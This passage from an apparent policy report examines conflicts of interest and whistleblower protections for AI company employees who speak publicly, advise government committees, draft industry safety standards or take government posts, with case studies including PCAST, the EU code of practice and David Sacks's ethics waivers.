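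Two Anthropic employees confirmed part of his account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and personally estimated the chance at above 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team, said he was posting in a personal capacity and that more senior employees were more concerned. Readers knew from Marks's disclaimer that Anthropic had not approved his words, but they took him seriously because of his job. Hubinger switched from "we" to "I personally" within two sentences, so it is unclear whom he meant by "we". The two statements are good evidence of what some senior staff believe, but much weaker evidence that the belief is correct.

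Senator Bernie Sanders responded within days by introducing a bill to create a cabinet-level agency for AI, according to a Townhall column by Erick Erickson. Hindustan Times reported that leaders of rival companies agreed that development should slow down, while President Trump said the only guardrail the country needed was a "strong and smart" president. Nate Soares, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, went to Washington to meet one representative and ended up answering questions from about six, according to an account quoted in thezvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. The pollster David Shor found that AI had gained as much importance to voters in a week as in the previous year, though it still ranked 22nd of 39 issues.

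Some of this would probably have happened anyway. The break-in at Hugging Face had already alarmed Congress, and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a version of the FRONTIER Act on July 23, according to The Stanford Review. Companies signed the White House accord three weeks after Coxon's post, but the timing alone does not show that he influenced it.

### Who helped spread the message

Critics soon asked whether Coxon had acted alone. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reported that three advocates of AI regulation reposted him within 15 minutes: Wildeford, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the AI Futures Project. Coxon had also received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, a foundation of Anthropic investor Dustin Moskovitz.

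In *Follow the Power*, the newsletter writer amuseonx traced grants to these advocates' groups. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is associated with Jaan Tallinn, recommended $516,000 for Encode AI in 2025 and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. The newsletter also lists $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute, but Wildeford works for the AI Policy Network, so that figure alone does not establish a link to him.

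These ties are documented, but the claim that donors organized the response is an inference. Amuseonx concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. Erickson's column concludes that the episode looks like an orchestrated campaign for regulatory capture. He says Anthropic's model Claude wrote the column with only a few edits from him. The column notes that 76% of a sample of 3,500 accounts that reposted Coxon were foreign, but this is weak evidence of a campaign without the same figure for other widely shared posts.

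The theory also doesn't explain the motive well. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and an investor who wanted helpful regulation could have found a less damaging way to get it than a viral accusation that the company was risking everyone's lives. A simpler explanation is that the people who fund and work on AI safety form a small community, from which Anthropic drew some of its early investors. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* adds that no fake grassroots campaign could get more than 100 million views in a day. Still, a few early reposts may have helped an unknown account reach its first large audience.

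There is better evidence that Coxon had professional help. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* reports that Pirate Wires, a publication that covers technology and politics, spoke to two people familiar with the matter and saw an email in which a communications firm, DEY., tried to book an interview for him. When the Fox News host Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, he answered "Not at all." Coxon has also said he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community. His answer to Baier was at best incomplete, though getting advice and publicity does not make a warning false or insincere.

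### What keeps employees quiet

Most employees who speak as bluntly as Coxon have left their companies. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, interviewed current and former lab employees about extinction, and most were former employees, according to thezvi. He says cultural pressure discourages current staff from speaking, and some, especially at Anthropic, lack permission. Hubinger and Marks were exceptions, but they lead teams, and a recent hire who depends on a manager's goodwill may be more cautious.

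Company policies on personal speech vary. A company may require approval for interviews, or say that staff do not speak for it. Gray Swan took the second approach in 2024, when it said that it did not discourage employees from sharing views on SB 1047 but that those views were not the company's.

Contracts are a more formal obstacle. A confidentiality agreement protects information such as model designs and unpublished test results. Coxon could criticize the race between companies without disclosing any secrets, but an employee who wanted to prove that a model had failed a safety test might have to break her agreement. A non-disparagement agreement bars criticism even when it relies only on public information.

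OpenAI used to back non-disparagement terms with the threat of lost equity but later relaxed them, according to Tech.co. Kokotajlo gave up his equity rather than sign an agreement that would have stopped him from talking about the company, Hetzner reported. Such terms put the most pressure on long-serving employees, who tend to have the most shares and know the most. Stock market listings may weaken this pressure by letting staff sell shares they have already earned. Anyone who quits would still lose unvested shares, as Coxon did.

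In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. Leaving frees people from their managers and approval rules, though usually not from confidentiality agreements. It also cuts them off from new information. If everyone who worried about safety followed Bengio's advice, the companies would have fewer employees likely to report hidden failures.

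### What protects them

California's SB 53 has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts for advice on regulating frontier models. Encode AI's *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025) quotes them as saying that conduct that clearly creates a risk "may not violate any existing laws". Ordinary whistleblower laws often protect only people who report illegal acts, but SB 53 also protects those who report evidence of catastrophic risk.

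The whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 has three limits. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which would leave out many engineers. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employee must also report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. Legislators wrote of the need to "alert policymakers and the public" to serious risks in the findings reprinted in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), but the whistleblower section does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper.

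Coxon would probably have met none of these conditions. He worked on pretraining and described a general danger publicly on X. A safety tester who found that her company had concealed a dangerous result would be in a much better position if she reported it to the attorney general.

Some state laws on political activity partly protect these employees. Sections 1101 and 1102 of California's Labor Code bar employers from controlling their employees' political activities or threatening to fire them over them. The state's Supreme Court read "political activity" broadly in *Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone* (1979), so signing a letter about an AI bill would probably count. The same law would cover an employee whose boss threatened to fire her for not signing. New York protects political activity outside work, but defines it as running for office, campaigning for a candidate or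 helping with political fund-raising, which probably excludes signing a letter about a bill. Neither state's law gives an employee the right to reveal trade secrets.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees who report substantial and specific dangers to public safety to Congress, regulators or supervisors, even where no law has been broken, and companies could not make employees sign those rights away. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

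### Lobbying rules and disclosure

Existing federal lobbying law covers neither public statements nor calls an employee makes on her own behalf, so it does not threaten the people who signed these letters. A broader rule could discourage employees from speaking. If Congress required frontier companies to report every conversation between their staff and officials about AI policy, an OpenAI researcher who disagreed with her company would have to tell it that she had gone to a senator. Of the first 1,134 signers of *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 were anonymous, and many of them would presumably stay silent if they had to give their names.

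The opposite risk is that companies would send lobbyists who claim to speak for themselves. A legislature could handle this by presuming that executives and policy staff speak for the company whenever they discuss its business with officials. Researchers would count as representatives only if the company sent them. This would change little for Amodei, who could never really make a purely personal appeal to a senator.

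Disclosing employer and equity is a lighter alternative. The letters already name employers, and signers could easily add whether they own shares. That would tell readers little about a letter from more than a thousand AI company employees, because most of the signers probably own shares. It would be more useful when one person asks the public to trust her. Even then, readers would have to work out whether her shares give her a reason to support or oppose a given policy, since an OpenAI shareholder might lose from a slowdown but gain from a rule that held back competitors.

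Coxon told Axios about his shares within a day, but this didn't settle the argument over him because his critics concentrated on who had helped him. Someone who makes a public warning should therefore also say which groups helped to prepare or publicize it. Legislators can require this of the experts they invite to testify. A law requiring it of every unpaid citizen who contacts an official would face the objections that won Ronald Calzone his case in Missouri. So for open letters and social media posts, this disclosure is better left as a custom that journalists enforce by asking.

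## Company staff on advisory committees and drafting panels

An employee who sits on a government advisory committee meets officials regularly and helps write recommendations they have asked for. Signing an open letter gives her no such access. Lobbying law exempts committee work, so the main safeguards are the rules on who may serve and how the committee works.

### Representatives and independent experts

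Outside members of a US federal advisory committee serve in either a representative or an individual capacity. Representative members give the committee the views of a company, an industry, a union or another group. Those serving in an individual capacity use their own best judgment on behalf of the government, usually as special government employees. These definitions come from *Revised Guidance on Appointment of Lobbyists to Federal Advisory Committees* (2014), issued by OMB, the White House's budget office.

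| | Representative capacity | Individual capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Views the member gives | Those of a company or group | Her own |
| Criminal law on financial conflicts | Does not apply | Applies |
| Financial disclosure | Normally none | Usually a confidential report |
| Registered lobbyists, under the 2014 guidance | Allowed | Barred |

A committee member may commit a crime if she works on a matter that affects her own finances or her employer's. But an ethics regulation lets members advise on a general rule that affects their employer only as part of a class. An OpenAI engineer serving as an independent expert could therefore advise on a testing standard for all frontier developers. The exemption covers only the interest that comes from her job, so her shares in the company could still disqualify her unless she got a waiver.

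Representatives are exempt from these rules because nobody expects them to be neutral. The exemption makes sense only if agencies classify members correctly. The Government Accountability Office found in 2004 that some agencies had appointed experts as representatives, which meant those experts were not checked for conflicts of interest. An agency could easily do the same with a company's safety researcher, and the rest of the committee might take the researcher for a neutral scientist.

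### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972, a US agency that sets up a committee with outside members must write a charter for it, announce its meetings in advance, keep detailed minutes and release its papers. The public may attend unless an exception applies, such as when members will discuss classified information or trade secrets. The membership must be "fairly balanced" in its points of view, though the Act sets no quotas.

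The Federal Advisory Committee Act exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials. In 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. applied this exemption to Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, although the plaintiffs alleged that industry lobbyists had taken part in its work. The court ruled that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto, so a task force of officials can invite company executives to every meeting without opening the meetings to the public.

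Turning an outside panel into a government office also avoids the Act, but it can bring the panel's members under ethics laws. In January 2025 the lawyer Kel McClanahan sued over Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency, which he considered an illegal advisory committee. He conceded that his case might become moot if the president made it a government office, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Elon Musk’s DOGE sued minutes after Trump inauguration*. But he doubted that Musk wanted to face the ethics laws that would then apply to him.

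Musk now co-directs a Pentagon panel that faces a similar lawsuit. The panel is conducting Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future warfare that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth commissioned on September 30, 2026. Musk's company SpaceX builds frontier AI models, and it has won more than $8 billion in defense contracts this year, according to El Cronista's *Weapons wish list* (2026). Three watchdog groups sued on November 2. They allege that the Pentagon published no charter, meeting notices or records, and that members have a financial interest in the technologies they are studying (MeriTalk, *Watchdogs Sue Pentagon to Halt Project Meridian Until Legal Compliance*, 2026). They also say that 19 of the 21 members come from the private sector.

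The Pentagon said in October that MITRE, a nonprofit contractor, is responsible for the analysis and recommendations and has safeguards against conflicts of interest. If courts accepted this as a reason not to apply FACA, an agency could avoid the Act by placing a contractor between itself and its advisers.

On November 23, Judge Amy Berman Jackson described the panel's activities as "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). She has not yet ruled on whether the panel is illegal. The panel's report is due on January 28, 2027, so the Pentagon may receive its advice before the court rules.

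### *Autor v. Pritzker*

In June 2010 President Obama told agencies to stop appointing federally registered lobbyists to advisory committees. POGO's *It's Final--No More Lobbyists on Federal Advisory Committees* quotes him as arguing that special interests have too much influence partly because their lobbyists "have special access that is not available to all citizens". The ban at first covered lobbyists whether they served as individuals or as representatives of a group.

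Six lobbyists who wanted to sit on the Industry Trade Advisory Committees sued. Congress created these committees so that trade negotiators would hear from industry. Each of the 16 committees covers one sector, and every applicant needs the sponsorship of a firm or organization involved in trade. Employees of Boeing and General Electric could sit on the aerospace committee, but the companies' registered lobbyists could not.

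Judge Jackson dismissed *Autor v. Blank* in 2012. She relied on *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that nobody has a constitutional right to make officials listen when they set policy. She reasoned that if the government may choose its advisers, it may choose ones who are not lobbyists.

An appeals court reversed her decision in January 2014. In *Autor v. Pritzker*, Judge David Tatel (2014) accepted that the government can decide whom to hear, but he thought *Knight* left open whether it can limit the constitutional rights of the people it chooses to hear. He wrote that the government's reading would let it exclude people from committees for their race or political opinions, and that its lawyer had nearly admitted this.

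Tatel then applied the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions. Under this doctrine, the government may deny someone a benefit for many reasons, but not on a basis that infringes a constitutional right, even if nobody has a right to the benefit. The lobbyists therefore had to show that a committee seat was a benefit and that the ban pressured them to give up protected activity.

The seats were unpaid, and members covered their own expenses. Tatel still considered the seats valuable, because members consult senior officials before, during and after trade negotiations, and the US Trade Representative has to tell them about significant departures from their advice. The ban also discouraged lobbying, which is protected as a form of petitioning the government, because a lobbyist who wanted a seat would have to do less of it. The government replied that lobbyists could still speak at hearings and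 public meetings. Tatel rejected this argument because a seat could be an especially effective way to influence policy.

However, the court did not strike down the ban. It sent the case back to Jackson to weigh the lobbyists' rights against the government's interest in choosing its advisers. Tatel suggested that she ask why a company's employees could represent it when its lobbyists could not. He also wondered how excluding lobbyists from committees full of corporate representatives protected "the voices of ordinary Americans", Obama's stated aim.

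The government never had to answer because OMB revised its guidance in August 2014 to admit registered lobbyists as representatives, while still barring them as individuals. The two sides then agreed to end the case, so no court has decided whether the original ban was constitutional. The lobbyists asked the government to pay their legal fees and lost, because the 2014 ruling had not guaranteed them a victory, according to Justia's *Autor v. Pritzker*.

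### How the ban rewards people who stay unregistered

The revised guidance removed the oddest result of the original ban, but registration still determines who can give independent advice. OMB confirmed that the ban does not apply to unregistered employees of organizations that lobby. In the earlier example, the AI company's policy lead, safety researcher and chief executive all lobby, but only the policy lead is registered, so only she is barred from serving as an independent expert. The chief executive remains eligible, although he has far more money at stake and probably more influence over senators.

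The policy lead could become eligible by stopping lobbying, or by cutting it below the registration threshold and letting her employer remove her from the register. OMB tried to prevent sham departures by requiring an "actual cessation of lobbying activities". But lobbying below the threshold is legal, so a company that wanted the seat could reassign some of her meetings to colleagues. If she crossed the threshold after her appointment, the agency would have to ask her to resign. No waiver is available, even for someone with rare expertise.

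KEI, which campaigns on access to knowledge, made a similar criticism in *OMB's Revised Guidance on Appointment of Lobbyists to Federal Advisory Committees* (2014). It pointed out that the ban missed both people who supervised registered lobbyists and people who tried to influence policy every day but did not have to register. This kind of rule can also damage the lobbying register by giving companies a new reason to keep names off it.

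A rule based on a person's employer and shareholdings would be harder to evade. It would probably also be easier to defend in court. *Autor* concerned a penalty for petitioning the government, whereas a rule against advisers with a financial stake would apply equally to an engineer who had never lobbied.

### The president's science council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) is the most prominent federal committee with AI executives on it. According to FedScoop's *Trump taps Mark Zuckerberg, Larry Ellison for science, tech advisory panel*, the 13 people President Trump appointed in March 2026 include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, and the investor Marc Andreessen. The co-chairs are David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, and Michael Kratsios,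 who runs the White House science office.

R&D World's *All 13 of Trump's first science advisors have a financial stake* (2026) traces each advisor's connection to AI. Oracle has a partnership with OpenAI worth more than $300 billion, Andreessen's firm has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and two advisors run energy companies that hope to power data centers. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) counts 12 of the 13 as executives or investors with significant interests in AI. The thirteenth is presumably John Martinis, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who co-founded a quantum computing company. His stake in AI looks much weaker than the others'.

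By contrast, 20 of the 30 members of President Biden's council belonged to the National Academies, the country's leading scientific societies, according to R&D World's *A science council without scientists*.

The current council members probably serve as individuals and have a duty to give the government their own best judgment, since members of earlier councils served as special government employees. The lists name each member's company, but that doesn't mean the member represents it. OMB warns that even the word "represent" in a committee's founding documents often describes a member's background instead of her legal role.

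That duty became harder to fulfill in October, when the White House's new AI task force asked PCAST for a report on AI risk (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability". Sacks is leading the study, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Zuckerberg and Huang, who sit on the council, had signed the White House accord on AI safety two weeks earlier, so the council will evaluate the kind of risk that their companies promised to control.

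The law on financial conflicts may not stop company staff from taking part in a committee's discussions of AI. It covers matters that focus on particular parties or on an identifiable class, so a broad report on the risks of AI might be too general to fall under it. A recommendation on how frontier developers should control their models would probably be specific enough. Zuckerberg would then have to stay out of the discussion or get a waiver, because his fortune, which R&D World put at $191 billion, consists mostly of Meta shares.

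In the council's defense, its members know more than most officials about how companies build and sell AI, and their employers are publicly known. Su also served under Biden. The council cannot make rules, and NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the task force says it will also consult consumer groups and civil liberties advocates. But consultation gives these groups much less influence than a seat would. The council can have up to 24 members, so the president could add independent AI safety researchers without removing anyone.

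### The 2024 homeland security board

In April 2024, the Biden administration's Department of Homeland Security named 22 people to its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, which advised on AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as well as civil rights leaders, academics, a governor and a mayor.

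This was a better balance of views than PCAST has now. But the department created the board under a law that lets the secretary exempt advisory committees from FACA, so the secretary could choose how open it was. The executives could hardly have set aside their companies' interests, whatever their formal capacity. In November 2024 the board published a framework that divided responsibility for safe AI among developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and others. The Trump administration ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees in January 2025.

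### Who is writing the January standards

The six companies that signed the White House accord have promised to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. These controls are meant to keep models from, for example, entering computer systems without permission. The signatories were Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

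The companies appear to be writing the standards. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* quotes the accord, in which their leaders agreed to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross lead a government working group on carrying out the accord. There seems to be no public list of the company staff involved or the officials helping to draft the text.

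Any company employee who works on the standards does so for her employer and has no government appointment, so the conflict rules for individual committee members do not apply to her. FACA probably does not apply either, as long as the companies are setting rules for themselves. It might apply if Clayton's group asked the six companies for joint recommendations on federal policy, but courts have read the Act narrowly when the government uses a group it did not create.

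This matters more because the accord, according to Hindustan Times, leaves open the possibility that its voluntary measures will eventually become law. A legislature that copied the January standards would adopt rules written by the companies they govern, and nobody outside those companies would know which stricter options they had rejected. The companies can reply that they understand their own systems best and that government standards would take much longer. They can also say that an outside auditor will check their work, though each company hires its own.

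The meetings also carry a legal risk for the companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that competitors who set standards together may raise antitrust concerns. An official who attended and kept a record could help with both problems, since the record would show whether the companies had discussed safety or agreed to limit competition.

### The European Union's scientific panel

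The EU's AI Act puts interest groups and independent experts on separate bodies. Companies, startups, civil society and academics sit on an advisory forum, where the European Commission must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the Commission's AI Office on general-purpose models. The panel can send the office a formal alert if it suspects a model poses a serious risk across the EU.

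Members of the panel must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and each must write a declaration of interests, which the Commission publishes. The AI Office must also manage potential conflicts of interest. A current Anthropic engineer could not meet these conditions. In the United States, she could serve on an advisory committee as an individual and advise on general rules for her own industry, subject to the limits on her shares.

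The EU's rule is easier to apply to employees than to a professor who used to work at Google or whose laboratory depends on free computing power from Microsoft. Experts interviewed in 2024 worried about this kind of dependence among academics. If the EU excluded everyone with such a tie, it might struggle to find people who have worked with the largest models, so it has to judge how strong each tie is. Public declarations at least let outsiders question that judgment.

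### How the EU drafted its code of practice

The same law created a different process for the code of practice, a voluntary document that shows how providers of general-purpose models can meet their legal duties. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the drafting in September 2024, including model providers, smaller companies, academics and civil society groups. Company staff and the other participants commented on successive drafts in four working groups, but only the 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. The Commission required the chairs to declare their interests and barred financial or other interests that could compromise their independence.

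The Commission gave model providers extra access by inviting them to separate workshops with the chairs during the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that this gave large technology companies a privileged position. They said civil society participants had far fewer chances to speak and often had to submit questions online and vote for the ones they wanted answered. Reporters Without Borders had already left the process in March because the draft did not protect access to reliable information.

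The Commission justified the providers' extra access on the grounds that the code was mainly for them to carry out. It also promised to give the other participants minutes of the workshops. The AI Act partly supports the Commission, because it lets the AI Office invite providers to help draw up a code and gives civil society only a supporting role. That makes the extra access lawful, but it doesn't answer the complaint that people whom AI might harm had less opportunity to be heard than the companies that might harm them.

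It is hard to tell how much the workshops changed. The third draft made it optional for companies to assess some risks, including large-scale discrimination, and critics blamed industry pressure. But companies were also pressing their case in public and through governments, and the chairs may have found some of their arguments convincing. The Commission published the final code in July 2025. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so the companies evidently did not get everything they wanted. They also had leverage outside the workshops, because they could refuse to sign, and a voluntary code without signatories would have been worthless.

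### Four safeguards for AI committees

*Balanced membership* works best on committees whose members openly represent interests. US courts can enforce it in extreme cases. In 2020, a federal judge ruled that a Justice Department commission on policing violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act because all its members came from law enforcement. Most disputes are less clear. Nvidia and AMD, for example, are competitors, but both want to sell more chips. A balanced AI committee would need members who do not profit from AI, and some of them would need technical training so that the committee does not have to rely on developers' engineers to judge which tests are feasible.

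*Published minutes* would help most with the January standards, which are being settled almost entirely in private. Companies have good reasons to keep some things secret, such as weaknesses in their models that hackers could exploit. The minutes could leave these out and still record who attended, what each company proposed and which proposals failed. People may then make their real bargains before the meeting, but a company that has to oppose an audit on the record will still need a reason it is willing to defend in public.

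*Industry evidence without a vote* would let an agency learn from company staff while other people decide. The EU's code shows that this can work on a large scale. Who writes the text matters more than who votes on an advisory body, because the government can ignore the vote. In the United States, however, denying industry participants a vote may exempt a task force of officials from FACA's openness rules under the Cheney ruling. Congress could fix this by requiring minutes whenever company staff regularly attend, whether or not they vote.

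*Declarations of interest* take little effort and are most useful when a person's interests are not already well known. Huang's stake in Nvidia is common knowledge, but an academic's stock options in a startup, or the shares a former OpenAI researcher kept, may not be. US committee members who serve as individuals usually file their declarations confidentially, so an official can check for conflicts but a journalist cannot. The EU's public declarations are better for a panel on frontier AI, because an official who has struggled to recruit an expert has a reason to overlook the expert's shares.

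## People from the AI industry who take government posts

US law applies stricter conflict rules to people who join the executive branch than to members of advisory committees, because officials can decide policy rather than only recommend it. Most of those rules concern what an official owns and who pays her. They deal less well with loyalty to former colleagues or hopes of returning to the industry.

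### What an official may not work on

The main rule is section 208 in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. An official commits a crime under it when all of these are true:

1. She works for the executive branch or an independent agency, full-time or part-time.
2. She takes part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter, for example by deciding it, investigating it or giving advice.
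3. She knows that she, or someone whose interests the law treats as hers, has a financial interest in it.

The law treats the interests of an official's spouse, minor children and general partners as her own. It also covers the interests of any organization that she serves as an officer, director, trustee or employee, or with which she is negotiating for a job, so an unpaid seat on a company's board counts as much as a paid one. The law applies only if the matter she works on would have a "direct and predictable effect" on one of these interests, according to the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024). A rule for frontier developers would normally have such an effect, but a policy for the whole economy would not. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five if the violation was willful.

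Section 208 forbids officials to work on matters that affect shares they own, but it does not forbid them to own the shares. An official with a conflict can recuse herself from the matter, sell the shares or get a waiver. Recusal is the simplest option, but it is little use if the conflict covers most of her job. Selling can bring a large tax bill, so the ethics office can issue a certificate that lets a full-time official postpone the capital gains tax if she reinvests in Treasury securities or diversified funds. Special government employees, who serve part-time, cannot get this certificate.

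To get a waiver, the official must first disclose the interest in full. Before she works on the matter, the person responsible for her appointment must then decide in writing that the interest is too small to be likely to bias her work. The test is easier for special government employees on advisory committees, for whom the need for their services must outweigh the potential conflict. Anyone can request a copy of either kind of waiver, though the agency may withhold some information. The system's weakness is that the person who grants the waiver is often the one who wanted to hire the official.

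### The rule on former employers

An official who has sold her shares may still feel loyal to her old company. For one year after leaving the company, she should stay out of any matter in which it is a party or represents a party, unless her agency authorizes her to take part. If the company gave her a special payment worth more than $10,000 because she was joining the government, the period is two years.

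These rules do not cover general policy. The Code of Federal Regulations (2005) gives the example of an Interior Department employee who received such a payment from a coal mine operator. She may help draft a law on restoring all coal mines, but she may not help decide whether her former employer has to restore a particular mine. The version in force in February 2026 still limited the two-year recusal to matters in which the former employer is a party or represents one. In her first week in government, a former OpenAI employee with no shares could therefore help write a testing standard for every frontier developer.

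President Biden issued an executive order requiring political appointees to sign a pledge that extended the recusal to two years for all former employers. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Even the pledge allowed an appointee from an AI company to work on general AI rules, unless she had recently been a registered lobbyist on the subject.

### An engineer with unvested shares

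Suppose an engineer leaves a frontier AI company for a full-time job at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests frontier models. She owns $1.5 million of the company's shares, and another $900,000 would vest over the next three years if she stayed.

An employee who leaves an AI company for a government post normally loses her unvested shares, so they create no conflict. If the company let them continue to vest, she would still have a stake in it, and section 208 would keep her out of matters that affected its value. Continued vesting could also violate section 209, which bars anyone but the government from paying a full-time official for her government work. The company could instead let the shares vest before she starts. If it made this exception only for people entering government, the ethics office would probably treat it as a special payment and require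 a two-year recusal.

Her $1.5 million of vested shares exceeds the limit of the small-holdings exemption, which generally covers up to $15,000 of stock when the company is a party to the matter. The exemption applies only to publicly traded stock, so even $5,000 of shares in a private AI company would not qualify. She may also need the company's permission to sell. If the shares cost her almost nothing, federal tax on the sale could reach 23.8%, or about $357,000, but the certificate would let her postpone the tax.

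| The engineer's situation | Testing her old company's model | Drafting a standard for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps her shares, no waiver | Barred | Barred if the standard would affect their value |
| Sold her shares, left less than a year ago | Needs authorization | Allowed |
| Sold her shares, got a special payment | Barred for two years without a waiver | Allowed |
| Sold her shares, left over a year ago, no special payment | Allowed | Allowed |

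A junior tester recused from work on her former employer's models could spend her first year testing other companies' models without much trouble. The same recusal would seriously handicap a director, because she could not approve or even discuss tests of models from one of the few companies that matter most.

The engineer in the example gives up $900,000, plus any cut in pay. If she kept her company job and served part-time, she would lose nothing, but the law would treat her employer's financial interests as her own, so she would need a waiver to do much useful work at the testing center.

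### Special government employees

The U.S. Code limits special government employees to 130 days in any 365. The only days that count are those on which the person is paid or does more than trivial work, so an appointment can last much longer than 130 days.

Section 209 does not apply to special government employees, so a company can keep paying a part-time official's full salary, even for the days she works for the government. Congress created the category to get occasional advice from people who would not give up their careers. The exemption is harder to justify for an official who sets policy for the whole industry that employs her.

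### David Sacks's waivers

In December 2024, Donald Trump named David Sacks the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks was then a partner at Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm he had co-founded. He agreed to serve on the condition that he could keep working at Craft, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025). He took no government salary. When Trump announced the appointment, Lai and Lowenkron (2024) reported that Sacks would have to recuse himself from matters that could affect his holdings.

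In March 2025 the White House gave him two waivers instead, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI. In a March 5 memo, White House counsel David Warrington waived any conflict in "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", The Lever reported. That wording covers rules for the whole industry but not a decision about a single company.

Sacks and Craft had by then sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency assets, at least $85 million of which belonged to Sacks. *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025) reports that he kept stakes in private companies, including a stake in BitGo, which stores digital assets for clients, that made up about 2.5% of his total assets. Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter to the ethics office, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), put all of his private cryptocurrency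 holdings at under 3.8% of his investment assets. The White House acknowledged that his work could change the value of these holdings, but reasoned that such a small share of his wealth was unlikely to affect his judgment.

This reasoning favors the rich. A billionaire can have $38 million in an industry and still pass a test with a 3.8% threshold, while an ordinary official with $20,000 of shares in one company may have to sell them or stay out of matters involving it. $38 million is still a strong reason to prefer one policy to another, even though a given sum matters less to a richer person. Warren noted that the public could not check the percentages because Sacks's financial disclosure report was confidential.

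The AI waiver became public only when the White House posted it online in June, according to Axios (2025). Sacks had already negotiated a deal in May to send 500,000 American AI chips, mostly from Nvidia, to the United Arab Emirates. His spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, said none of his holdings benefited from the deal. The Revolving Door Project says he held investments in the company that makes Nvidia's chips, but does not show that he still owned them at the time of the deal.

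Sacks and Craft were selling their stakes in Meta, Amazon and xAI. The White House said Sacks had started or completed the sale of over 99% of his holdings in companies that could raise a conflict. The New York Times nevertheless counted 449 AI-related investments that he had kept, directly or through Craft. One waiver classified only 11 of them as AI interests. The other 438 appeared as software or hardware companies, although they advertised AI products or services and 41 had "AI" in their names.

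The White House argued that many of the software companies did not yet use AI in their main business "in any material way", but conceded that many probably would. This argument has some merit, because almost every software company now advertises AI and some barely use it. It is much less convincing for Palantir, which sells AI-powered automation but was classified in the waiver as "software as a service". The public filings did not give the value of the remaining stakes or the dates of the sales, so the count of 449 shows how widely Sacks had invested but not how much he stood to gain.

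Kathleen Clark, a government ethics scholar at Washington University in St. Louis, called the waivers "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance", according to an NPR story published by The Public's Radio. She thought they lacked an objective analysis of the conflict. Public Citizen's *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve* called for Sacks to resign. Clark's comparison is fair in one respect, since a valid waiver permits conduct that would otherwise be a crime. But Congress created waivers for this purpose, and at least the cryptocurrency waiver did not cover decisions about individual companies.

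Sacks replied that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of promising investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. As a part-time official he could not postpone the tax on those sales, which makes the loss more believable. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had concluded that he had no conflicts. That does not fit the documents, because he would not have needed waivers without conflicts. According to Warren's letter, the cryptocurrency waiver stated that the White House had consulted the ethics office but made the decision itself. Trump had fired the office's Senate-confirmed director a month earlier.

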